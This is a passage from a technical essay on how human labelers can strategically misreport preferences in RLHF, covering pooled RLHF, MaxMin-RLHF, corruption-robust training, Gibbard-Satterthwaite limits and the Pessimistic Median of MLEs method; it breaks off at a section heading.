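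A labeler can easily understate his preferences, at least roughly. Suppose labeler 1 in the maximin example, whose parameter is (1, 0), answers half his pairs by coin toss and the rest honestly. On pairs that differ by one unit of conciseness, he picks the concise response 62% of the time instead of 73%, and his fitted weight on conciseness is 0.47. A weight of 0.5 or less makes the method choose his favorite output every time, as long as it learns a separate reward for him. The coin tosses shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones. A true reward difference of 1 falls to 0.47, a difference of 3 falls to 0.98, and no fitted difference can exceed 1.10 (ln 3).

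So a labeler who is bored half the time can get the same result as one who has worked out the theory.

### Who has a stake in the policy

A strategic labeler must care about what the trained system does. Someone who labels for pay may never use it, and his employer can check his work. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) discusses comparisons made by ChatGPT users, who are occasionally shown two responses and asked which is better. These users have a stake because they are judging answers to their own questions. The company also can't check them as it would a hired annotator, by slipping in questions with known answers or repeating a question to see if the answer changes, because the users write the prompts.

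Cai and Li worry that users have no incentive to answer carefully. Their concern is with indifferent users, whereas a strategic user cares about the outcome, but not about recording his preferences accurately. A user base could easily contain both kinds.

Organizations that speak for a stakeholder group are more likely to label strategically. They have a stake in the outcome and the resources to study the rule, and they may be among only a few parties whose rewards the method combines.

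### Ordinary RLHF and misranking

Standard RLHF doesn't learn a separate reward for each labeler, but labelers can still manipulate it because it acts like a Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that it matches a version of the count that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can assign any score to any option.

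In this example, five labelers compare three responses, X, Y and Z, and always pick the one they prefer. Labelers 1 and 2 rank them X, Y, Z. Labelers 3 and 4 rank them Y, Z, X. Labeler 5 likes X best and picks between Y and Z at random.

| Average share of comparisons won | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Labeler 1 picks Z over Y | 60% | 55% | 35% |

With honest answers, Y gets the highest reward. It loses to X in 60% of their comparisons but beats Z in 90%, and the Borda count averages the two results. If labeler 1 pretends to prefer Z to Y, Y beats Z in only 70% of their comparisons and X gets the highest reward. Labeler 1 then gets his favorite response instead of his second favorite, without giving any false answers about X.

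To tell this lie, the labeler has to know that Y is the main rival to X, and the lie works only if X and Y are close. If 1,000 labelers each compare every pair equally often, one labeler's false answers about Y and Z lower the average for Y by only 0.05 percentage points.

### Ordinary RLHF and exaggeration

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) includes a theorem that pooled RLHF is strategyproof when labelers always pick the response they prefer. The misranking example seems to contradict this theorem.

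The difference is how the trained system uses the reward. In the Borda example, the system always gives the response with the highest reward. The 2026 paper assumes that the system is given two responses at a time and picks one at random, with the probabilities implied by the fitted reward. If prompts have the same distribution in training and in use, every labeler's welfare is then the same as if the system drew a labeler at random for each pair and copied his choice. Under that rule, labeler 1's false answers would only make the system choose Z over Y more often, which he doesn't want.

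Practical systems can fall between the two models. If the KL penalty has strength 1 and the reference model produces both responses equally often, the policy chooses between them as in the 2026 paper. A weaker penalty moves the policy toward always giving the top response.

The same paper proves that the protection disappears once labelers' picks are noisy. Suppose the picks follow the BTL model, and each labeler supplies the same share λ of the labels on every kind of prompt. If a labeler with true parameter θ reports νθ, his utility rises strictly with ν for almost any θ. He can therefore always gain by exaggerating more, so he has no best report.

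The mechanism is easy to see with one pair of responses. Let d be the labeler's true difference in reward between them. The system copies him with probability λ, so if he always picks the better one instead of following the BTL formula, his expected utility rises by

λ · d / (1 + exp(d))

| True difference d | Honest rate for the better response | Gain from always picking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.11 λ |
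| 1 | 73% | 0.27 λ |
| 1.3 | 79% | 0.28 λ |
| 3 | 95% | 0.14 λ |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03 λ |

No labeler can gain more than about 0.28 λ on a pair this way. In one of the 2026 paper's datasets, 2,387 annotators compared language model responses. If each supplied an equal share of the labels, the largest possible gain would be about 0.0001 units of reward, which is hardly worth the effort. Under MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, labeler 1 gained 0.25 no matter how many labelers opposed him.

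A labeler's share can be much larger on a rare topic. A user who supplies a third of all comparisons about a local dialect has a third of the influence on those prompts, even if his share of the whole dataset is negligible. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes equal shares on every kind of prompt. The case is still allowed by the paper's underlying formula, which depends on how often the pool picks each response to each prompt.

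Exaggeration can also do damage when nobody intends it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 0.5, and 20% prefer information about the grant by 3. Average welfare is then 0.2 higher with the information. If everyone answers as the BTL model prescribes, users choose the information in 49% of comparisons. If everyone always picks what they prefer, the figure drops to 20%.

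The low-income students can do little about this, because they already pick the information 95% of the time when they answer honestly. The majority can exaggerate far more.

### What real annotators' answers look like

The evidence that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF and pessimistic social welfare comes from worked examples and from Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs, because the simulated labelers in the two methods' own papers were honest. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested either method against strategic labelers, human or simulated.

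Such a test would be hard to interpret if it found no manipulation. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a similar difficulty with auctions trained by machine learning. Researchers use an algorithm to search for lies that would benefit a bidder. A weak search can miss them, so an auction may pass the test and then fail one that uses a better search.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of how consistent annotators are when, as far as anyone knows, they aren't trying to manipulate anything. They examined two datasets in which people had rated prompts or responses on scales up to 100, and counted one annotator's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

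In the first dataset, PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both figures can be right only if the less consistent half of annotators supplied at most about a third of the pairs, so the 56% is based on relatively few ratings per person.

The researchers also looked at 44 cases in which an annotator had rated the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that in 25 of them the annotator probably had no real opinion. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

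In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found gaps of at least 15 points in 36% of 673 observations. But the observations came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt really was more harmful than the other, so a gap could be correct. The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test, and in those 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

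Pairwise picks may be steadier than ratings. Still, people this inconsistent will often produce a weak fitted preference, which is also what an understating labeler wants to produce. Cai and Li's model of users shows how hard it is to separate the two. They assume that a user picks the first of two responses with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

where p is the share of the population that prefers the first response, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for full attention. A fully attentive user with p = 0.6 picks the first response 60% of the time. So does a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and p = 1. No amount of data on their picks distinguishes them.

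Cai and Li avoid this problem by drawing the two responses from different language models and assuming that p has the same known average for everyone. If that average is 0.6, a user who picks the stronger model's response 52% of the time gets an attentiveness of 0.2. He may be guessing most of the time, understating on purpose, or paying full attention with unusual tastes. The filter would treat all three alike, and would give a high attentiveness to a user who exaggerated in favor of the stronger model. Even distinguishing full attention from pure guessing takes about 270 comparisons per user, if the developer accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction.

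Removing inconsistent annotators also changes the outcome. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

They also describe the 13-point gap between the two halves as the amount by which filtering shifts the average rating. But if the halves supplied equally many ratings, removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Part of the link between consistency and severity may also be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can hardly be inconsistent.

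Even so, a developer who used such a filter to stop labelers from understating their preferences could change nearly one verdict in five without removing anyone who misreports, because a labeler who misreports consistently would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about honest annotators who read "helpful" in an unusual way and apply that reading every time. The developer also couldn't use demographic, ideological or psychological traits to screen for inconsistency in advance, since they explained almost none of it.

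### What training that is robust to corrupted labels covers

Some researchers have designed RLHF methods that tolerate bad labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume that the data reflected one true reward until an adversary arbitrarily corrupted a fraction ε of it. When the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space well, their method looks for the reward parameter and the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that fit each other best, and ignores the rest.

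They prove that the suboptimality of the resulting policy is then nearly proportional to ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupt. With weaker coverage, one of their bounds grows with the fourth root of ε, which is much less reassuring because that root is 0.32 when 1% of the data is corrupt.

In pooled RLHF, the guarantee covers a labeler who lies in every answer. If he supplies 1% of the data, the corrupted fraction ε is at most 0.01, whatever his motive. But the guarantee assumes a single true reward, and honest labelers who disagree violate that assumption as much as liars do.

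In the earlier example, an 80% majority picks X over Y nine times in ten, a 20% minority does so one time in ten, and X wins 74 of 100 pooled comparisons. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, the best-fitting subset leaves out 20 of the 26 answers for Y, and X wins 92.5% of the remaining 80. The method discards most of the evidence of the minority's preferences and fits a reward more extreme than the majority's own.

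Applying the same procedure to each labeler separately doesn't help. A labeler who lies in all his answers corrupts all his data, so ε is 1 and no honest answers are left for comparison. His answers also fit the BTL model well, but with the wrong parameter.

The procedure would exaggerate honest labelers' preferences. Suppose the true difference between two responses is 1 for an honest labeler, so he picks the better one 73 times out of 100. Leaving out the ten answers that fit worst removes ten of his picks for the other response, which raises his fitted difference to 1.46.

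In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method adds an adjustable correction for each comparison and penalizes the total size of the corrections, so most stay at zero. They prove that it recovers the true reward and identifies the outliers, provided the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. In experiments on robotic control and text generation, the method made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of disturbance.

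A labeler who supplies a fixed share of the data and always lies breaks that condition. If he corrupts 100 labels out of 10,000, he corrupts 10,000 out of a million, so collecting more data from the same people doesn't dilute him. An exaggerating labeler changes fewer labels, but the number still grows in proportion to the dataset. In the utilitarian example, labeler 1 needs to change only about nine picks in a hundred to make his lie (2.5, 0) work. The changed picks all favor the output he actually prefers, so they look less like outliers than the honest answers they replace.

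## What any strategyproof rule must give up

If filters and robust training can't stop a strategic labeler, the remaining option is a rule under which no labeler can gain by lying. A voting theorem from the 1970s shows that very few such rules exist. Kleine Buening and colleagues use it to prove that a strategyproof RLHF method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof has a gap when the method makes random choices, but a short separate argument gives the same ratio.

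### The theorem about voting

A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of the candidates and returns a winner. The rule is dictatorial if one voter, fixed in advance, always gets his top choice. Such a rule is strategyproof because the dictator already gets what he wants and no other voter can change the winner.

Another kind of strategyproof rule holds a majority vote between only two candidates, also fixed in advance. A voter who lies can only help the one he likes less. The drawback is that a third candidate can't win even if everyone ranks him first.

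Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that if at least three candidates can win and there is no dictator, any voting rule without an element of chance is open to manipulation, meaning that in some situation some voter gains by misstating their ranking. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are.

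*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* contains a lemma that helps explain why so few rules are strategyproof. Under a strategyproof rule, each person in effect gets their favorite outcome from a menu that depends only on what the others report. If their own report could change the menu, they might have a reason to lie. The rule picks a single outcome for everyone, so that outcome must be each person's favorite from their own menu. With three or more possible outcomes and no restriction on people's rankings, this can happen only if one person's menu contains every outcome and everyone else's contains only the outcome that person chooses.

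Allowing randomness makes a few more rules strategyproof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that any strategyproof random rule is a lottery over rules that are each either "unilateral" or "duple". A unilateral rule responds to only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule can elect only two fixed candidates. If the rule must also never elect a candidate when everyone prefers another, it has to be a lottery over dictators, such as drawing one ballot at random and electing its top choice.

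### From rankings to reward parameters

Unlike voters in an election, labelers in RLHF reveal how strongly they feel, so it isn't obvious that the theorem applies. Kleine Buening and colleagues connect RLHF to elections in their Theorem 3.5 by using an RLHF method to run an election.

There is one prompt and one output for each of m candidates. Each output has its own feature, which is 1 for that output and 0 for all others, so a labeler's parameter is simply a list of his rewards. A voter's ranking becomes a parameter as follows, where δ is a tiny positive number:

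- 1 for his first choice
- 1 − δ for his second choice
- δ(m − j) for his choice in place j, from third place down

So the top two outputs are almost equally good, and the rest are almost worthless. The method receives the comparisons that labelers with these parameters would make, and the output it chooses wins the election. For now, suppose the method doesn't randomize and receives enough comparisons to reveal each reported parameter exactly.

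If a voter could gain by misstating his ranking in this election, the corresponding labeler could gain by misreporting his parameter. So if the RLHF method is strategyproof, the election is too. By the theorem, either the election has a dictator or at most two candidates can ever win.

Here is the dictator's case with five labelers, four outputs and δ = 0.01. Labeler 1 is the dictator.

| | Output a | Output b | Output c | Output d |
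|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of labeler 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reward of each other labeler | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.008 |

The method chooses a, although labeler 1 would lose only 0.01 from a switch to b and the other four would gain 1 each. The approximation ratio is 0.2/0.998, just over one fifth. With k labelers, the ratio approaches 1/k as δ shrinks.

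A method confined to two outputs can do even worse. Suppose it can choose only c or d, and all five labelers rank the outputs a, b, c, d. The best it can do is c, which gives everyone 0.01 when a would give everyone 1. The ratio goes to zero with δ. (Kleine Buening and colleagues ask for at least four labelers at this step, but the step actually needs four outputs. With only three, one of the two permitted outputs would always be someone's first or second choice.)

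### What the bound measures

By Theorem 3.5, the worst-case suboptimality is at least (k − 1)/k, which is 0.8 for five labelers. Suboptimality is a difference in welfare, but the proof divides that difference by the welfare of the best policy. In the table, the difference is 0.798 and the ratio is 0.7996, which are close because the best output gives everyone a reward close to 1.

Rescaling the rewards changes the plain difference but not the loss as a share of the optimum. The parameters in the table have a length of about 1.41. If the length limit B is 1, all the rewards must shrink by that factor, and the plain difference falls to 0.57, while the share stays at 0.7996. So (k − 1)/k is best read as a share of the optimum. That reading also leads to the paper's Corollary 3.6, that the approximation ratio of a strategyproof method is at most 1/k.

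The corollary also needs the qualifier "in the worst case", which Kleine Buening and colleagues include in the published abstract but not in the preprint's. If all labelers have the same favorite output, even a dictatorship achieves a ratio of 1.

### Methods that use chance

For random rules, the proof relies on an extension of the theorem. It cites a later version from Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), in which people need not submit rankings. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe strategyproof random rules as lotteries over dictatorships and duples. But the theorem also allows unilateral rules that are not dictatorships, such as choosing at random among one fixed voter's top few candidates, an example from the blog post *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013).

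This difference matters in the case the proof uses, where each labeler has a different first choice but all have the same second choice, b. A dictatorship never chooses b, and a duple is unlikely to include it because there are many other outputs. But a rule that tosses a coin between labeler 1's top two outputs chooses b half the time. With five labelers, it achieves about 60% of the best welfare in this case, well above the 20% limit the proof is meant to establish.

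The 1977 theorem also covers only rules that are strategyproof for all utility functions, as Lederer points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*. The election built from an RLHF method guarantees honesty only for voters whose rewards match the ones in the construction. This difference doesn't matter for rules that don't use chance, because a voter's ranking alone settles which of two outcomes he prefers. If a rule uses chance, he may have to compare his second choice for certain with a gamble between his first and third, and then the sizes of his rewards matter. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, finding all the strategyproof rules for people who weigh gambles this way is a long-standing open problem.

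The bound of 1/k still holds, because one can prove it without such a list. Suppose each of k labelers likes a different output and gets nothing from any other. Labeler i gets a reward of wᵢ from his output, so his utility is wᵢ times the probability that the method chooses it. Whatever the size of wᵢ, he wants that probability to be as high as possible. Under a strategyproof method, the probability therefore can't depend on the wᵢ he reports, because he would otherwise report whichever value made it higher.

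Let every wᵢ equal a tiny number ε. The probabilities of the k outputs add up to at most 1, so at least one labeler, say labeler 1, gets his output with probability at most 1/k. If we raise his true reward from ε to 1 and leave everyone else's as it was, that probability doesn't change. Choosing his output for certain would now give a total of 1, but the method gets at most 1/k + ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

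This argument applies to every method, random or not. It supports the ratio in Corollary 3.6 but not the difference in Theorem 3.5, because the best average welfare in this example is only 1/k.

### Letting a random labeler choose

A simple method achieves the bound by drawing one labeler uniformly at random and training the policy that his reported parameter ranks highest. A labeler's answers matter only if he is drawn, and in that case honest answers get him his favorite policy. He therefore never gains by lying, as long as the comparisons reveal his parameter exactly.

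Suppose that no labeler's reward for any output is negative. Write Uᵢ(π) for the utility of labeler i under policy π, πᵢ for his favorite policy, and π* for the policy with the highest total utility. When the draw falls on labeler i, the total is at least Uᵢ(πᵢ), since nobody else's utility can be below zero. And Uᵢ(πᵢ) is at least Uᵢ(π*), because πᵢ is his favorite. Each labeler has a chance of 1/k, so

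expected total ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ Uᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ (1/k) Σᵢ Uᵢ(π*)

The last expression is 1/k of the best total. No strategyproof method can guarantee a higher share for every problem, so by this narrow measure the random draw is as good as any other strategyproof method.

The dictator has to be chosen at random. A fixed dictator who gets 0.01 from his favorite output and nothing from the others could impose it on four people who get nothing from it and would each get 1 from another output. Total utility would then be 0.01 instead of 4, a ratio of 0.0025.

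The guarantee also requires that rewards are never negative. Suppose each of five labelers has a favorite output that gives him 1 and everyone else −1, while a compromise gives everyone 0.9. The random draw then produces an average reward of −0.6. Measuring each labeler's utility relative to his own worst output restores the guarantee without changing anyone's favorite, but the guarantee then applies to a different ratio.

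### Noisy picks

Real comparisons only estimate a labeler's parameter, so the random draw gives labelers a small reason to exaggerate. Suppose a labeler prefers one of two outputs by 0.25 and compares them 100 times. If he answers according to the BTL model, his fitted reward ranks them correctly about 90% of the time. If he always picks the output he prefers, it always ranks them correctly, which raises his expected utility by about 0.026 if he is drawn.

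No method can remove this incentive completely and still respond to its labelers. A labeler with parameter θ and a second with parameter cθ, where c is a small positive number, rank all policies in the same order. A strategyproof method must therefore give them equally good outcomes by that order, or one would gain by answering like the other. As c shrinks toward zero, the second labeler's answers approach coin tosses. With a finite number of noisy picks, the expected outcome changes smoothly with the pick probabilities. So the first labeler does no better by answering honestly than by tossing a coin for every answer.

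Under a strategyproof method, the labeler with parameter θ does best by answering honestly, so no answers can serve him better than coin tosses. The same holds for a labeler with parameter −θ, whose gains are the first labeler's losses, so no answers can serve the first labeler worse than coin tosses either. Since this is true for every θ, a labeler's answers can't affect the policy's average features.

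Exact strategyproofness is therefore useful only as a limiting case with unlimited comparisons. With finite data, a method that learns anything from its labelers can at best be ε-strategyproof.

### Comparison with a manipulated welfare rule

Even a guarantee of 1/k is better than what a rule that maximizes reported welfare can offer, since that rule's ratio can approach zero when a labeler lies. In the 11-labeler example behind Proposition 3.4, one lie left the welfare rule with a ratio of 0.01. A random draw would choose the good output ten times out of eleven, for a ratio of 0.91.

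But the best policy in that example is worth unusually little, and in more ordinary cases the order reverses. The table gives approximation ratios for that example and two others with 1,000 labelers. In the second row, 800 labelers get 1 from one output and 0 from the other, and 200 have the opposite preferences. In the third, each labeler has a favorite output that gives them 1 and everyone else 0, and a compromise output gives everyone 0.9.

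| Example | Random draw | Welfare rule with one liar |
|---|---|---|
| 11 labelers with very weak preferences | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 labelers split 80 to 20 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1,000 labelers with a good compromise | 0.001 | 1 |

The liar has no effect in the last two rows because the best output leads by a total of 600 in one and 899 in the other. A single labeler could overcome that lead only if the length limit were very large. The random draw uses only the drawn labeler's favorite output, which makes it strategyproof but also makes it ignore the compromise.

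In the 80 to 20 case, a majority vote would also be strategyproof, since there are only two outputs, and it would achieve a ratio of 1. So the random draw has the best worst case of any strategyproof method, but it isn't the best one for every problem.

The last column assumes that only one labeler lies. If all 1,000 labelers in the third example pretended to dislike the compromise as much as they really like it, the welfare rule would choose one labeler's favorite and do no better than the random draw. A developer choosing between the two rules would need some idea of how many labelers are likely to lie and how much all the labelers' preferences have in common.

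### The assumption one can drop

The voting theorem assumes that voters can hold any ranking of the candidates, and the proof satisfies this assumption by giving every output its own feature. With too few features, linear rewards can't produce every ranking. For example, two features allow at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four outputs, and at most 90 of the roughly 3.6 million rankings of ten outputs.

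A language model's many features don't exempt it from the theorem, though. The proof for deterministic methods needs only four outputs, and a model with thousands of features can easily represent any ranking of four outputs. The argument for random methods needs at least as many outputs as labelers. If there were only m outputs and a larger number k of labelers, a method could ignore the labelers, choose an output at random, and secure 1/m of the best welfare when rewards aren't negative, which is more than 1/k. Language models meet this requirement because they can produce far more responses than any developer has labelers.

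Structure in the labelers' preferences could make a difference. Suppose the outputs differ only in length, and each labeler has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, covers the standard result that choosing the median of the ideals is then strategyproof. If three labelers want 100, 150 and 400 words, the answer has 150. The labeler who wants 400 can change that only by claiming to want fewer than 150, which makes the answer shorter. The median rule has no dictator and allows far more than two lengths to win.

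Kleine Buening and colleagues instead restrict what policies can do, by assuming that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, within fixed limits. The construction behind Theorem 3.5 violates this assumption because its features are the outputs. A policy's average features are then the probabilities of those outputs, which must add up to 1, so a policy can't raise one without lowering another.

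If a policy can make responses more polite without making them less concise, the dispute over politeness is separate from the dispute over conciseness. Since rewards are linear, each labeler wants either as much of a feature as possible or as little as possible. A majority vote between these two options for each feature gives no labeler a reason to lie.

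## Rules that limit the gain from misreporting

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs, a method based on the idea of a majority vote on each feature. An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate, here of a labeler's reward parameter. The method takes the median of the labelers' weights on each feature instead of their average. Other researchers propose methods that take a vote on each query rather than each feature, charge or pay labelers, or adjust how much each labeler counts.

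### Why a median resists extreme reports

Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's 1980 paper *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* for the median result in the previous section. Suppose five labelers put weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on politeness. The first labeler dislikes politeness and wants the combined weight to be negative.

| Report of the first labeler | Mean of the five weights | Median of the five weights |
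|---|---|---|
| −0.4, the truth | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| −2 | −0.22 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.3 |

By exaggerating his weight fivefold, the labeler makes the mean negative. The median stays at 0.2 because it depends only on how many weights lie on each side of it, and his weight was already below it. He can move the median only by reporting a weight above 0.2, which would raise it when he wants it lower.

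### How the method works

Pessimistic Median of MLEs has five steps:

1. Fit a separate reward parameter to each labeler's picks.
2. Put a confidence set around each estimate. As in pessimistic social welfare, the set is an ellipsoid, and here its radius is roughly √((d + log(k/δ))/n).
3. Take one parameter from each labeler's set and compute the median weight on each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice of parameters gives a set of possible medians.
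4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The third step is the main change from pessimistic social welfare, which averages the parameters.

Using a median makes the method strategyproof only under the previous section's assumption that a policy can set each feature independently. That assumption means that the average feature vectors of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box in d dimensions.

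With a box and exact estimates, the best policy for the median weights raises every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and lowers every feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the signs of the weights matter. If a labeler likes politeness and its median weight is positive when he is honest, he already gets as much politeness as possible. If the median is negative, more than half of the labelers have reported negative weights. He isn't one of them, so no report of his can make the median positive. The same reasoning applies to every feature, so honesty is his best strategy whatever the others report.

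This proof assumes that the median is one of the labelers' own weights. With an even number of labelers, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle weights, and the proof no longer holds. With two labelers, that average is the same as the mean. A developer can avoid this problem by always using the lower of the two middle weights, or always the upper.

### When features can't move independently

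The proof depends heavily on the box, and without it labelers can manipulate the median. The earlier outputs a = (1/2, 1/2) and b = (3/4, 0), where the features are conciseness and politeness, show how. A policy can only mix these two outputs, so more conciseness always means less politeness. Suppose three labelers have the parameters (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0.9). The median on each feature gives (1, 0.9), and the method chooses a. If labeler 1 reports (2, 0), the median becomes (2, 0.9), and the method chooses b. His utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while total utility falls from 2.45 to 2.25.

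It is hard to say how close a language model comes to satisfying the assumption. The preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues reports no experiments, and the features in a model's last layer probably don't vary independently. There is also a geometric limit. If a model has d features and its feature vectors have length at most 1, the largest cube of reachable averages extends only 1/√d from its center in each direction, which is 1/64 for 4,096 features.

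A KL penalty also weakens the guarantee, because the trained model then depends on the size of the median as well as its sign. Suppose responses are either polite (+1) or rude (−1), the reference model produces both equally often, and the penalty has strength 0.5. With the five honest weights above, the median is 0.2 and the trained model is polite 69% of the time. The labeler with that weight would prefer polite responses every time, since his utility doesn't include the penalty. If he reports 1, the median rises to 0.3, the next labeler's weight, and the share of polite responses rises to 77%. He can't raise it further, so a median still limits exaggeration better than a mean does.

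### How much a labeler can still gain

Finite data give labelers a reason to exaggerate, as they do under the random draw. Suppose a labeler's weight on politeness decides the sign of the median, and he compares 100 pairs that differ by one unit of politeness. His fitted weight has a standard error of about 0.2. If his true weight is 0.1, the fitted weight is negative about 31% of the time, and the policy then minimizes politeness when he wanted it maximized. He can make this mistake very unlikely by exaggerating his weight.

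Ignoring pessimism, this misreport raises the labeler's expected utility by 0.06. The gain is at most about 0.07 for any true weight, because a labeler with a large weight rarely gets the wrong sign and one with a tiny weight loses little from it. With 10,000 comparisons, the maximum gain falls to about 0.007.

Theorem 4.1 of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives a general bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i can gain at most

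C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

The square root is the usual error in estimating d weights from n comparisons, and it halves when n quadruples. The number of labelers, k, appears only inside a logarithm. The constant C includes the factor 2 + exp(BL) + exp(−BL), which is about 5 when BL is 1 and about 150 when BL is 5. This factor grows quickly because large reward differences are the hardest to estimate.

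The coverage coefficient κᵢ measures how badly labeler i's comparisons determine the value of the policy they cover worst. Results about the quality of a learned policy usually require good coverage of only the best policy. Here a lie might make the method learn any policy, so the comparisons have to cover all of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that if the other labelers are honest, it is enough for the comparisons to cover the policy that the method learns when everyone tells the truth.

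Covering every policy takes many comparisons when there are many features. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the box is the largest cube that fits, κᵢ is at least √d/2, however well the developer chooses the comparisons. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound is then at least d/(2√n). Reducing this to 0.1 takes 2,500 comparisons per labeler with 10 features and about 420 million with 4,096. A labeler's actual gain may be much smaller than the bound, but with 4,096 features the theorem does little to rule out a large gain.

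### A gap in the bound

The bound includes only labeler i's own coverage, but his gain from misreporting may also depend on how well the other labelers' comparisons cover the features. The proof in the preprint assumes that labelers can treat each feature separately even when the other labelers' parameters are uncertain. This assumption can fail when a confidence set is a tilted ellipsoid, where the uncertainty about one weight depends on the value of another.

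Suppose there are three labelers and two features, each of which can range from −1 to 1:

- Labeler 1 has the parameter (0.1, 0.1), and the method knows it exactly.
- Labeler 2 has the parameter (−1, −1), which the method also knows exactly.
- Labeler 3 has two weights that add up to 0.5, but his comparisons hardly show how to divide them. His parameter could lie anywhere between (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1).

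If labeler 1 is honest, the possible medians include (0.1, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Any policy that moves either feature away from zero has a negative reward under at least one of them, so the method leaves both features at zero. If he reports (1, 1) instead, the possible medians are exactly labeler 3's possible parameters. The two weights in each add up to 0.5, so raising both features to the maximum has a worst-case reward of 0.5. The method therefore raises both to the maximum, and labeler 1's true utility rises from 0 to 0.2.

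More comparisons by labeler 1 wouldn't help, since his parameter is already known. The developer could collect better data from labeler 3. Or the method could use a separate confidence interval for each feature instead of an ellipsoid, which would make the features independent again, as the proof requires.

### The three-feature attack under the median

The median can still stop some attacks when the box assumption fails. In the example with 11 labelers, one labeler made pessimistic social welfare choose a worthless output by pretending to care about alliteration. His true parameter was (0, 1, 0), for accuracy, politeness and alliteration, and the other ten labelers had (0.1, 0, 0).

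| | Honest report (0, 1, 0) | Lie (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average parameter | (0.091, 0.091, 0) | (0.091, 0, 0.091) |
| Median on each feature | (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| Choice by the average | a | b |
| Choice by the median | a | a |

The lie doesn't change the median, and no other report would, because 10 of the 11 weights on each feature are identical.

In practice, the ten zeros would be noisy estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.2, an extreme report raises the median weight on alliteration by about 0.025 on average. That is a quarter of the 0.1 lead that accuracy gives a, so the lie would work only if the estimation errors happened to favor it. The shift in the median shrinks as labelers make more comparisons, whereas the shift in the average stays at 0.091.

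### How good the learned policy is

Theorem 4.2 bounds the suboptimality of the policy that Pessimistic Median of MLEs learns from honest labelers. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

C √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C k √((d + log(k/δ))/n) · c*

where c* measures how badly the best policy is covered by the labeler whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term is the cost of using a median when social welfare depends on the mean, and it is supposed to shrink as labelers are added. The second is the cost of estimating every parameter from finite data.

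Because the second term has a factor of k, adding labelers makes this part of the bound worse. If we ignore constants, the logarithms and c*, the two terms are equal when n = k³, which is 1,000 comparisons each for 10 labelers and a million each for 100.

This factor probably comes more from the proof than from the method. The proof replaces the labelers' estimates with their true parameters one at a time and adds up the possible changes in the median. But for a single feature, if no estimate is off by more than 0.1, the median can't be off by more than 0.1 either, however many labelers there are.

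Kleine Buening and colleagues state in Proposition 4.3 that the same bound holds if labelers exaggerate their weights without changing any signs. They reason that such exaggeration only protects the sign of the median from estimation error. It would then be harmless or even useful, unlike under pessimistic social welfare.

### The gap between the median and the mean

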